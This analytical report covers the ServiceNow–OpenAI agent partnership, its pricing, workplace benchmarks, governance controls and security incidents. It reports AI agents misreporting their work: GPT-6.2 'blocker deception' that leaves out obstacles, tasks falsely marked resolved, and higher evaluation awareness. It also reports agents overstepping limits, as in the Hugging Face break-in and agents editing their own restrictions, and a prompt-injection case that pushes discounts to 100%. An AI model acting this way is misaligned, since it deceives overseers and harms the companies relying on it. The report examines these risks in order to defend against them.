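| ServiceNow, with an OpenAI model | ServiceNow's subscription and any extra usage | A fee from ServiceNow for the model |
| ServiceNow, with Claude | ServiceNow's subscription and any extra usage | Nothing |
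| ChatGPT, calling ServiceNow | ChatGPT, plus ServiceNow's subscription and any extra usage | The company's payment for ChatGPT |

ServiceNow is also an OpenAI customer in its own right.

The two companies haven't disclosed what ServiceNow pays for OpenAI's models, or the size of the revenue commitment that Tech Newsday reported. ServiceNow's accounts show only that the direct cost of delivering its products and services rose nearly 60% from a year earlier, to about $1.21 billion in the third quarter, while revenue grew by 20.5%. Write-offs for acquisitions explain some of the increase, but even if all of them were included in this cost, the rest would still have risen by more than a third. The remaining costs include data centres and support staff as well as AI models, so OpenAI's share could be large or quite small.

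If ServiceNow reaches its $1.7 billion target and spends, say, a fifth of that on models, it would pay its model suppliers $340 million a year. OpenAI would share this with Anthropic and any others that customers choose.

Selling through ServiceNow benefits OpenAI beyond the first year's income. OpenAI doesn't have to persuade each customer to buy another application, or send its own engineers to learn how the insurance company approves purchases. Demand is also steadier than for a chat window, which employees may forget about. Once ServiceNow uses a model to sort incoming incidents, the model runs whenever something breaks, including at weekends and in offices where nobody has ever opened ChatGPT.

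OpenAI has less control over this income, though, because ServiceNow sets the price that the customer sees. OpenAI sets the price of ChatGPT, so it has a reason to want requests to start there, even though it also earns money from those that start in ServiceNow.

The companies also have different interests in the price of models. McDermott told investors that software companies benefit as AI gets cheaper. In the illustrative calculation, if the model's cost falls from three cents to one and the customer still pays five, ServiceNow's margin on each action doubles from two cents to four. OpenAI would need three times as much use to earn the same revenue. The insurance company might notice the lower cost and ask to pay less than five cents.

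Usage pricing can also make customers pay for an agent's failures. If the model picks the wrong finance database twice before it finds the right one, it has used computing power three times, and ServiceNow's software may have run three searches. Unless the insurance company's contract charges per completed request, the company could pay both suppliers for the two failed attempts as well as the successful one.

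## How reliably agents complete workplace tasks

How often the insurance company pays for failed attempts depends on how often its agents fail. Researchers estimate the failure rate with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks scored by an agreed method. Several of the main benchmarks for agents in business software come from ServiceNow's own research group.

### ServiceNow's first benchmarks

In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents a web browser and a working copy of ServiceNow. They set 33 kinds of short task, such as sorting a list, filling in a form or ordering a laptop from a catalogue, and varied the details to make 19,912 versions. The instructions included every value the agent had to enter. For ordering tasks, scoring software then searched the database for an order with the right items and quantities.

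OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the most tasks, 42.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 completed 6.1%. GPT-4o completed 78% of the catalogue orders but none of the tasks that required filtering a list, because the filter was in a hidden menu that it couldn't operate. Part of this result reflects the difficulty of operating the interface, which an agent avoids when it reaches ServiceNow by calling a tool through Action Fabric.

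*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combined such tasks into 341 workflows. In one, the agent sets up a new employee by creating an account, ordering a laptop and recording who has it. Each workflow came in two versions. One listed the steps, while the other gave the agent only a ticket and left it to look up the company's rules. The best version of GPT-4o completed 3.8% of the tasks with listed steps and none of the others. Fifteen people, most with little or no experience of ServiceNow, completed 93.9% of a sample of the tasks after about half an hour of training.

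The agents' mistakes included trying to click buttons that didn't exist and carrying on as if an action had worked when the page hadn't changed.

Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a model that it says sets a new standard for using computers and browsers. But researchers still build on the tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) adapts them into a set of 330 and checks the results on a live ServiceNow system.

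### Longer tasks with company rules

In ServiceNow's newer benchmark, *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), agents use tools instead of a browser, which is closer to how ChatGPT connects to ServiceNow. It simulates a company with 512 tools and 164 database tables. The researchers tested 14 models on 1,150 tasks in IT, human resources, customer service and everyday office software. A human expert needed about nine steps for an average task and 34 for the longest.

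In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires articles found by automatic search to be labelled "suggested". In the researchers' example, the agent labelled the article "resolution" instead. It also didn't send the email, because it didn't follow the links from the case to the customer's address. Scripts check the final state of the database, and the agent gets no credit for a task if any check fails.

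Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, at 37.4%. GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that both companies mentioned in January, completed 31.8% overall at its high reasoning setting and 21.7% of the IT service tasks. No model completed more than 28.5% of the IT service tasks, the kind of work ServiceNow is best known for.

The researchers also included 30 tasks that the agent should have refused, for example because a tool was missing or the request broke a rule. At the insurance company, someone might ask the agent to give database access to a colleague whose account is no longer active. The best model refused these tasks without changing any records only 53.9% of the time.

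Most of the difficulty was in planning. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan written by an expert, its score rose from 16.7% to 55.7% on customer service tasks and from 17.6% to 33.3% on IT service tasks. The model could carry out many of the steps but often failed to identify which ones the rules required. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools did not lower its average score, so ServiceNow's advice to keep each MCP server small may matter less for accuracy than the company suggests, at least with a few dozen tools.

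#### Newer models on the same tasks

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark on newer models, using its own agent software. In its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in July with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 47%. Human resources and IT service management were still the hardest areas.

In early December, Claude Fable 5 still led Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with an unchanged score of 51.1%. Two Gemini models were just behind. The leaderboard included GPT-6.2 at several reasoning settings, including low and medium, but none ranked in the top three.

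This is surprising because models improved so much at other things in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematical ability may not help much with learning one company's rules about labels and approvals. Some of the workplace benchmark's checks may also reject work that a manager would accept.

Other checks may be too lenient. In a sample task from Artificial Analysis, an agent preparing for an audit has to create a folder of four documents, share it with two auditors until 28 February, mark two incidents as resolved but not closed, and delete an old budget report. Five checks cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access. An agent that closes the incidents fails. But none of the checks, as Artificial Analysis describes them, covers the budget report, so an agent that didn't delete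 it could apparently pass.

Atomicwork, which sells a competing service desk, makes a similar criticism of ServiceNow's benchmark, saying that an agent can pass with much of the work unfinished. It also objects that the agents receive the right tools at the start, whereas in a real company they may have to find them.

In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), agents must find the tools they need as part of the test. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications. Their tasks spread one piece of work over several programs, such as a sales database, an inbox and a calendar, and include irrelevant and misleading records. When they published the benchmark in April, the best models scored below 10%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so this figure is a baseline that doesn't cover the latest models.

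IT work also includes diagnosing technical faults. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested how well agents find the causes of incidents in Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run their applications. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47%.

### Why small error rates add up

An agent that is good at every step can still fail at many long workflows. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets two steps right is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. For twenty steps, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

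| Success at each step | All 4 steps right | All 10 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | Over 99% | 99% | 98% |

This calculation should include only the steps that depend on the model. If replacing a laptop takes twenty steps and ServiceNow's fixed rules handle sixteen of them, the model handles four. If it gets each of those right 98% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 92% of the time, provided the fixed rules work. This is a good reason to keep a workflow system underneath the agent.

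#### Checks and retries

The insurance company can also check for mistakes after each of the twenty steps. Suppose a fixed rule catches 80% of the failures, and the agent then retries that step once, again with a 98% chance of success. The chance of completing the whole workflow rises from 67% to about 92%. Nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes that the rule missed, so nobody knows about them at first.

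A retry works well when the first attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as a slow network. It helps much less when the model has misinterpreted the request. If the model interprets "the finance database" as payroll, it may well choose payroll again. If only half the retries succeed under the same rule, the figure falls to about 79%.

Retries can also cause new errors. If a laptop order goes through just before the connection fails, the agent receives no confirmation and may order a second one. The tool should check for an existing order before creating another.

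#### Errors that come together

The 67% figure is calculated as if mistakes were independent, but in practice one mistake often leads to others. If the company's records name the wrong manager for an employee, every step that involves the manager may go wrong.

Suppose the company runs the twenty-step workflow 1,000 times and 2% of the steps fail, for a total of 400 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about 330 workflows contain at least one, and most of those contain only one or two. If the mistakes all fall in the same 20 workflows, the other 980 have none, even though the success rate per step is still 98%.

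The benchmark results suggest that mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks in the Artificial Analysis test, where tasks average about five checks. If the checks were independent, it would have completed roughly 31% of tasks with five checks each, but it completed 51% of the actual tasks. Some of the difference may be because certain tasks have fewer than five checks.

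Malay and colleagues found that commercial models completed about 35% of four-step tasks and just under 20% of sixteen-step tasks. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at each step, a 35% completion rate at four steps would fall to about 1.5% at sixteen. The actual drop was much smaller, so many failures seem to come from something that affects the whole task, such as a misread policy, which can spoil a short task as easily as a long one.

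Clustering is less helpful when the agent and whatever checks its work make the same mistake. A second AI model that reads the same unclear policy may approve the first model's error. Querying the database to see whether the order exists is a better check because it doesn't depend on either model's reading of the policy.

A company also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds today will succeed tomorrow. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) discusses pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Another agent might also average 90% because it always succeeds at nine of ten equally common kinds of request and always fails at the tenth. The insurance company could then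 send the tenth kind to a technician and let the agent handle the rest.

### How much ServiceNow's platform might help

In ServiceNow's *Measuring what matters for enterprise AI*, Li, Nemala and Aggarwal (2026) describe the company's benchmark results as "the floor of what's possible", because the models ran without ServiceNow's guardrails, fixed workflows or process for passing important decisions to people. They argue that the large improvement when models were given expert plans shows the value of a platform that provides this kind of support.

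This is partly right. A workflow is a plan already written, and an agent that only has to start the right one avoids much of the planning that was hard for the models. But the experts in the experiment wrote a plan for each particular task, while a workflow has to cover thousands of similar requests. Workflows may therefore improve results less than the expert plans did.

The article's three authors work for ServiceNow, which sells the platform they recommend. The article contains no score for ServiceNow's own agents on the same tasks, so a customer can't tell whether the platform raises a score of 50% to 60% or to 95%.

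### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

An unfinished task does less damage if the agent reports that it is unfinished. In November 2026, about three weeks after the partnership expanded, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

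OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the models, covers this in a section on "blocker deception". The omission causes the same trouble even if it isn't the deliberate lie that the name may suggest.

Suppose an employee at the insurance company can't connect to the private network from home. The agent needs a security certificate to fix this, but the file is missing. The agent reinstalls the connection software, marks the incident as resolved and writes that it has repaired the connection, so the technician moves on. The next morning, the employee finds that she still can't connect. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the technician could have replaced it in a few minutes.

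If ChatGPT misreports the status of the analyst's database request, ServiceNow's record is still right. But if the agent wrongly marks an incident "Resolved", the mistake enters that record, and the incident counts as a problem the agent has solved. In tests by Malay and colleagues, models sometimes made a related mistake, declaring a task complete before they had carried out every step.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A ServiceNow workflow that calls the model directly presumably wouldn't include those instructions, so ServiceNow or the customer would need to write similar ones. The company could also require evidence, such as a successful connection from the employee's laptop, before an incident closes.

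Two tests can't show how often this would happen on a real service desk. Test results may also differ from ordinary behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

### What companies report from real use

Real deployments could answer some of these questions, but most published figures count the people who can use an agent, which doesn't show that it saves money. If the insurance company gives ChatGPT Work to 5,000 employees, perhaps 2,000 use it in a given week. The agent completes some of their requests correctly, and some of that work saves time that the company can put to other use.

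#### Uber

The announcement of Uber's ChatGPT Work rollout gave no results from the 1,000-person pilot. OpenAI and Uber promised to share how employees use the agent, and with what results, as the rollout continues (Constantin, 2026, *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*). Uber presumably liked what it saw in the pilot, but it may have judged the agent by employees' opinions or by the price rather than by how reliably it completed tasks.

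ChatGPT Work at Uber runs by default on GPT-6.1 Sol, apparently in part because it costs about a fifth as much as OpenAI's top model. Benchmark scores for the most expensive models may therefore not apply to most of Uber's work.

Uber had also reportedly spent its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code by April. That suggests very heavy use, but in August its chief technology officer said the era of spending freely on AI was ending. In July, Uber cut a tenth of its customer service team and linked the cuts to its push to use AI. ChatGPT Work came out that month, so it probably wasn't the reason. The cuts lowered Uber's wage bill, but they don't show whether customers got equally good answers afterwards.

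#### Samsung

OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all employees worldwide in its consumer devices division. OpenAI wrote that Samsung's employees work more efficiently with ChatGPT but gave no measurement to support this. It also reported that weekly Codex users in Korea had grown by nearly 800% since the start of February, but that figure includes users outside Samsung, such as those at LG Electronics, another large customer.

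#### ServiceNow and its customers

Customers' use of ServiceNow's agents rose more than 13-fold, but this figure measures activity and may include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The clearest measured saving for ServiceNow's own employees is still the cut of up to 95% in salespeople's preparation time. That figure is the best case, and the tool that produced the saving uses Claude, not an OpenAI model. The rollout of ChatGPT Work and Codex to all staff has had little time to produce results.

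| What the figure measures | Published examples | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | More than 30,000 Uber employees; all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and its device division worldwide | OpenAI, the seller |
| Use | More than 13-fold growth in customers' use of ServiceNow's agents | ServiceNow, the seller |
| Completed work | None in the Uber or Samsung announcements | |
| Measured savings | Up to 95% less preparation time for ServiceNow's salespeople, with Claude | Anthropic and ServiceNow, which are business partners |

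Sellers publish their best numbers, and access is the easiest to count. Savings are harder to measure because someone has to subtract the time people spend correcting the agent. Suppose the insurance company's agent marks 600 incidents as resolved in a month and saves a technician ten minutes on each, or 100 hours. If 60 of them are actually unresolved and each takes 45 minutes to fix, the company loses 45 of those hours. It also has to subtract the time technicians spend checking the other 540.

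## Permissions, security and responsibility for an agent's mistakes

A technician might lose 45 minutes if an agent wrongly marks an incident as resolved. The harm to the insurance company could be far greater if an agent lets the wrong person read medical claims, and a regulator might ask how it happened. ServiceNow claims its platform can limit, monitor and stop any agent a company uses, including OpenAI's.

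### What ServiceNow's controls can prevent

#### Permissions

ChatGPT's requests run under the analyst's permissions, so it can't fetch salaries that she can't see in ServiceNow herself. In January OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 would "respect governance and permissions", but ServiceNow's software checks the permissions, whatever the model does.

The check doesn't catch an authorised change that is wrong. Say a database administrator asks ChatGPT to give Sam Patel access to claims payments. The company employs two people called Sam Patel, and the model picks the one in marketing. The administrator is allowed to add anyone, so ServiceNow makes the change.

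An agent also inherits permissions that the employee should have lost. Someone who moved from finance to claims three years ago may still be able to open payroll records. She has probably forgotten about them, but an agent searching on her behalf could find them in seconds.

ServiceNow sells access-control software based partly on technology from Veza, an identity security firm it finished buying in March. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts six autonomous security products built on Armis and Veza* (2026) describes two of the products. One controls what AI agents can reach, whichever company made the model. The other can revoke permissions and close accounts that belong to software rather than people.

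#### Limits for each agent

In October ServiceNow announced AI Passport, a digitally signed credential that identifies an agent and lists what it may do, which systems it may use and who is accountable for it. ServiceNow's software checks these limits while the agent works. Gillin describes a demonstration in which another company's customer service agent could give refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through automatically, but the software rejected one for $40.

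Fixed limits like this help against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) quotes an example from Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow vice president, in which an agent allowed to offer 10% discounts falls for such an attack and starts offering 100%. The limit was presumably only in the agent's instructions, because discount software that enforced it would have rejected the larger discount.

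The $25 limit wouldn't stop an $18 refund to the wrong customer, and it might not stop a thousand of them. An agent could also split a $40 refund into two of $20. The insurance company would need to limit the daily total as well, and look for repeated payments to the same person.

The other systems also have to check the passport. ServiceNow says it uses open specifications so that other companies' products can issue and verify these passports. If the payroll system doesn't check an agent's passport, an agent with a payroll password can do whatever that password allows.

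#### Approvals

An approval lets a person stop a mistake before it does damage. A manager who sees that Sam Patel works in marketing may ask why he needs the claims payments. This only works if the approval page shows his department and the manager reads it. With forty requests waiting on a Friday afternoon, she may approve them all without reading them. Agents could make this worse by making it easier to send requests.

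The manager also sees only what the agent submitted. If the model misinterpreted the analyst and wrote a plausible reason for access she never wanted, the request will still look sensible.

#### Activity records

AI Gateway's log of tool calls can help a company find and reverse an agent's mistake, though it doesn't prevent one. Without the log, the company may find only an analyst's name on a change and not know whether she or the agent made it.

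Even a complete log of tool calls records only what the agent did, not why. Any explanation is more likely to be in the ChatGPT conversation.

#### AI Control Tower and the stop function

ServiceNow said in a May press release on Business Wire that AI Control Tower already had integrations with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it added more than 400 connectors for finding AI in other suppliers' products, along with a way to detect "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without telling the IT department. An employee who pastes a claim into a personal chatbot on her own phone would still be hard to detect.

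McDermott calls the stop function a "kill switch", according to Moore. But Pitre said it was more than an on-off button, and Nenshad Bardoliwalla, who runs ServiceNow's AI products, compared it to a dimmer switch.

A customer can pause an agent by cancelling its session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep it signed in. The customer can also restrict the agent to approved tools, or deactivate it by revoking its credentials altogether. If the customer restores the agent, ServiceNow records an explanation.

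If the insurance company cut off ChatGPT in this way, ChatGPT could no longer read or change anything in ServiceNow. It could still reach the employee's email and shared files through its other connections until an administrator closed those too.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work either. An agent that makes one change every two seconds makes 300 in ten minutes, and people may take longer than that to notice. Approval requests it has already sent would stay in the managers' queues unless somebody withdrew them.

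Stopping an agent could also disrupt work the company needs it to do. If an agent assigns all the incidents for the claims website, deactivating it on a Friday night could leave a serious fault without a technician until Monday. Pitre said ServiceNow can show which business processes depend on an agent. She would pause and investigate an agent that had stopped producing results, but would "pull the plug" on the one giving 100% discounts.

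ServiceNow can't see everything an agent does. Anthony writes that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches, from the employee's device to the network. ServiceNow works with Okta, which manages sign-ins for companies, to protect agents' identities and session tokens.

#### The Control Tower Alliance

On 28 October, the day the partnership expanded, ServiceNow also announced an alliance of 11 companies around its control tower. The founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Okta and Amazon Web Services. ServiceNow says it will test and certify members' products before offering them to customers.

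Frontier's *ServiceNow’s AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't show that every integration is available or that the integrations have reduced customers' problems. It advises companies to inspect the certification and run their own tests. It also warns that a single control system could become hard for customers to leave and impossible for them to check independently.

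OpenAI's membership is modest evidence that the companies are partners, because a company determined to keep all control of its agents would be less likely to join. However, joining commits OpenAI to little that is visible so far.

### The security problems of 2026

ServiceNow's controls protect the insurance company only if attackers can't bypass them. Two of the main security events of 2026 involved weaknesses in ServiceNow's platform, and another involved OpenAI's agents.

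#### Customer data in June

ServiceNow disclosed in June that a person who hadn't signed in could, in certain circumstances, get information from customers' systems. The company had received a confidential report of a similar problem on 22 April through its bug bounty programme, which invites outside researchers to report weaknesses. The activity it later investigated began on 2 June. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts on 5 June, 44 days after the April report.

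TechInformed's *ServiceNow issue turns SaaS patching into a data exposure test* reported that someone had successfully queried some customers' systems. ServiceNow contacted those customers but didn't disclose how many there were or the kinds of information involved.

ServiceNow said it believed the activity came from security researchers or from customers doing their own research. The researchers told the company they hadn't used or kept any data. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, thought it was too early to call all of it harmless, because at least one computer linked to the activity also seemed to have targeted other companies' services.

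Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs made a different criticism in SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers not hackers accessed data*. He said customers had been exposed no matter who accessed the data, and those on ServiceNow's hosted service could not fix the problem themselves. He also said the logs recorded the requests under a guest account, so they looked like routine activity and a security team could have overlooked them.

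This weakness was in ServiceNow's platform, not in OpenAI's models, and ServiceNow fixed it almost five months before the October expansion. It still matters to the partnership because checking an employee's permissions does little good if someone else can read the same data without signing in.

#### Critical weaknesses in August

On 27 August ServiceNow published fixes for four more weaknesses in its platform. It rated three of them 10.0, the highest possible severity score. In certain circumstances, an attacker without an account could have used them to run code, or to read or change a customer's data.

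ServiceNow updated its hosted systems itself. Customers who run the software on their own computers had to install the fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026). On 28 August, none of the four flaws was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

In July, the security firm Defused reported that attackers were exploiting an earlier weakness. It later corrected its report to say that the code it had captured matched a demonstration published by the firm that discovered the weakness. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that the activity involved systems it hosts. In September, the company fixed another five weaknesses, two of them critical (三村, 2026, *ServiceNow AI Platformに5件の脆弱性*).

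The August weaknesses were in general parts of the platform, not in the connection to ChatGPT. But an attacker who can change a customer's data may also be able to change its access rules or the record of who approved what. The insurance company's auditors would then have trouble relying on those records to check what its agents did.

Large software companies fix serious weaknesses all the time, and a high number can partly mean that more people are looking for them, so these events don't show that ServiceNow is less secure than its competitors. But installing updates promptly matters more when customers use ServiceNow to govern agents, especially if they run the software themselves.

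#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and the attack was foreseeable.

The incident took place in a research test and didn't involve ServiceNow's products. The agents were also working on a cybersecurity task. The analyst's copy of ChatGPT has only three tools, for database requests, so it has much less opportunity to do harm.

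But some companies will give agents far wider powers. If the insurance company lets an agent run under an administrator's account, the agent may be able to edit the rules that restrict it. The company would be safer if agents' accounts could never change permissions, approval rules or logs. It should also be able to shut an agent down using a system that the agent can't reach.

### Who holds the data and the logs

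When an analyst asks for access to the finance database, OpenAI and ServiceNow each hold only part of the record. OpenAI has her conversation, while ServiceNow has the manager's decision and its own activity log. If the company uses Okta to sign people in, Okta has a third set of records.

An investigator would have to put these together using the times and the request number. This is easy for one request but much harder for an agent that ran overnight and made 400 calls to six systems, some of which use London time and others California time.

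ServiceNow's published shared responsibility model leaves much of the work to the customer. The customer is the data controller, the organisation that decides how and why it uses personal data. It also decides who can access the information in its ServiceNow system, sets up the controls and identifies which data is sensitive. If an administrator gives the whole marketing department access to medical claims, ServiceNow can reasonably say that its software applied the customer's settings.

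#### Retention and training

The company has to decide how long to keep each set of records. Deleting ChatGPT conversations after 30 days would leave less personal information for an attacker to steal, but it would also destroy evidence. After the June incident, Michal advised ServiceNow's customers to check at least the last 90 days of logs, which a company that had kept only 30 days of logs couldn't have done.

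The two suppliers also have different defaults for training on customer data. OpenAI's general policy is not to train its models on business customers' data unless they agree. With ServiceNow's MCP console, as Nugraha noted, the customer has to opt out. An administrator who has read only OpenAI's policy could easily assume that nobody will train on the analyst's request.

OpenAI's general policy may not settle what happens when ServiceNow calls an OpenAI model in the background. In that case ServiceNow is OpenAI's customer, and the insurer's data reaches OpenAI under a contract the insurer didn't sign. The insurer should ask ServiceNow how long OpenAI keeps the data and whether anyone at either company can read it.

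#### Liability

OpenAI and ServiceNow haven't published their contract, so outsiders can't tell how they would divide the cost of an agent's mistake. OpenAI's January announcement says its models will help carry out work "end to end" but doesn't mention liability.

The insurance company's own contracts would matter more to it. Business software suppliers usually limit what they will pay for a failure, often to about one year's fees. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit, but those agreements are normally confidential.

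Suppose a wrongly granted permission leads to a leak that costs the insurance company $5 million. The company pays ServiceNow $1.2 million a year and OpenAI $600,000. If both contracts limit liability to a year's fees, the company can recover at most $1.8 million, even if it proves that both suppliers were at fault. It may recover nothing if the contracts require customers to check a model's output before relying on it.

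AI Passport names an employee as the accountable owner of each agent. This helps the company know whom to contact when an agent makes a mistake, but it doesn't require a supplier to pay for that mistake.

### One mistaken access grant

The analyst asks ChatGPT to request read access to the claims payments until the end of December. The model enters "read and write" instead of "read". Her manager approves the request without noticing the error, and ServiceNow gives her the access. A week later, she sorts what she thinks is her own copy of a table and changes the payment dates on 200 real claims.

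Every permission check worked. The analyst was allowed to request access, the manager was allowed to approve it, and the database let the analyst make changes because she now had permission. The company would need evidence from all three organisations to find out who was responsible.

| Organisation | What it would need to show | Where the evidence should be |
|---|---|---|
| The insurance company | What the analyst typed, how its administrator had described the tool, and what the manager saw before approving | The ChatGPT conversation, the tool's settings and the approval page |
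| ServiceNow | What request it received, whether its checks ran as the customer had set them up, and whether the access matched the approval | The request record, activity log and AI Gateway log |
| OpenAI | Which model and instructions ChatGPT used, what tool call the model produced, and whether ChatGPT asked the analyst to confirm it | OpenAI's records of the conversation and the call |

If the analyst typed "read" and the tool call contained "read and write", the model made the first mistake. If the administrator wrote a description instructing the model to request both unless the user objected, the insurance company made the first mistake. If the call contained only "read" but ServiceNow granted more, the fault was in ServiceNow's software or in the workflow the customer had built on it.

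In all three cases, OpenAI and ServiceNow could both argue that the manager who gave approval had the chance to refuse. That argument is weaker if the approval page showed the name of the database but not the level of access.

Repeating the request later might not help, because a model can give different answers to the same message and OpenAI may have replaced the model with a newer version. The company therefore needs a record of the original tool call. Before an accident happens, it should find out whether each supplier can provide that record and how long the supplier keeps it.

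It could also easily avoid this mistake. If hardly anyone needs to change the claims payments, the administrator can remove the access level from the tool and have ServiceNow always grant "read". The few people who need more can fill in a form.
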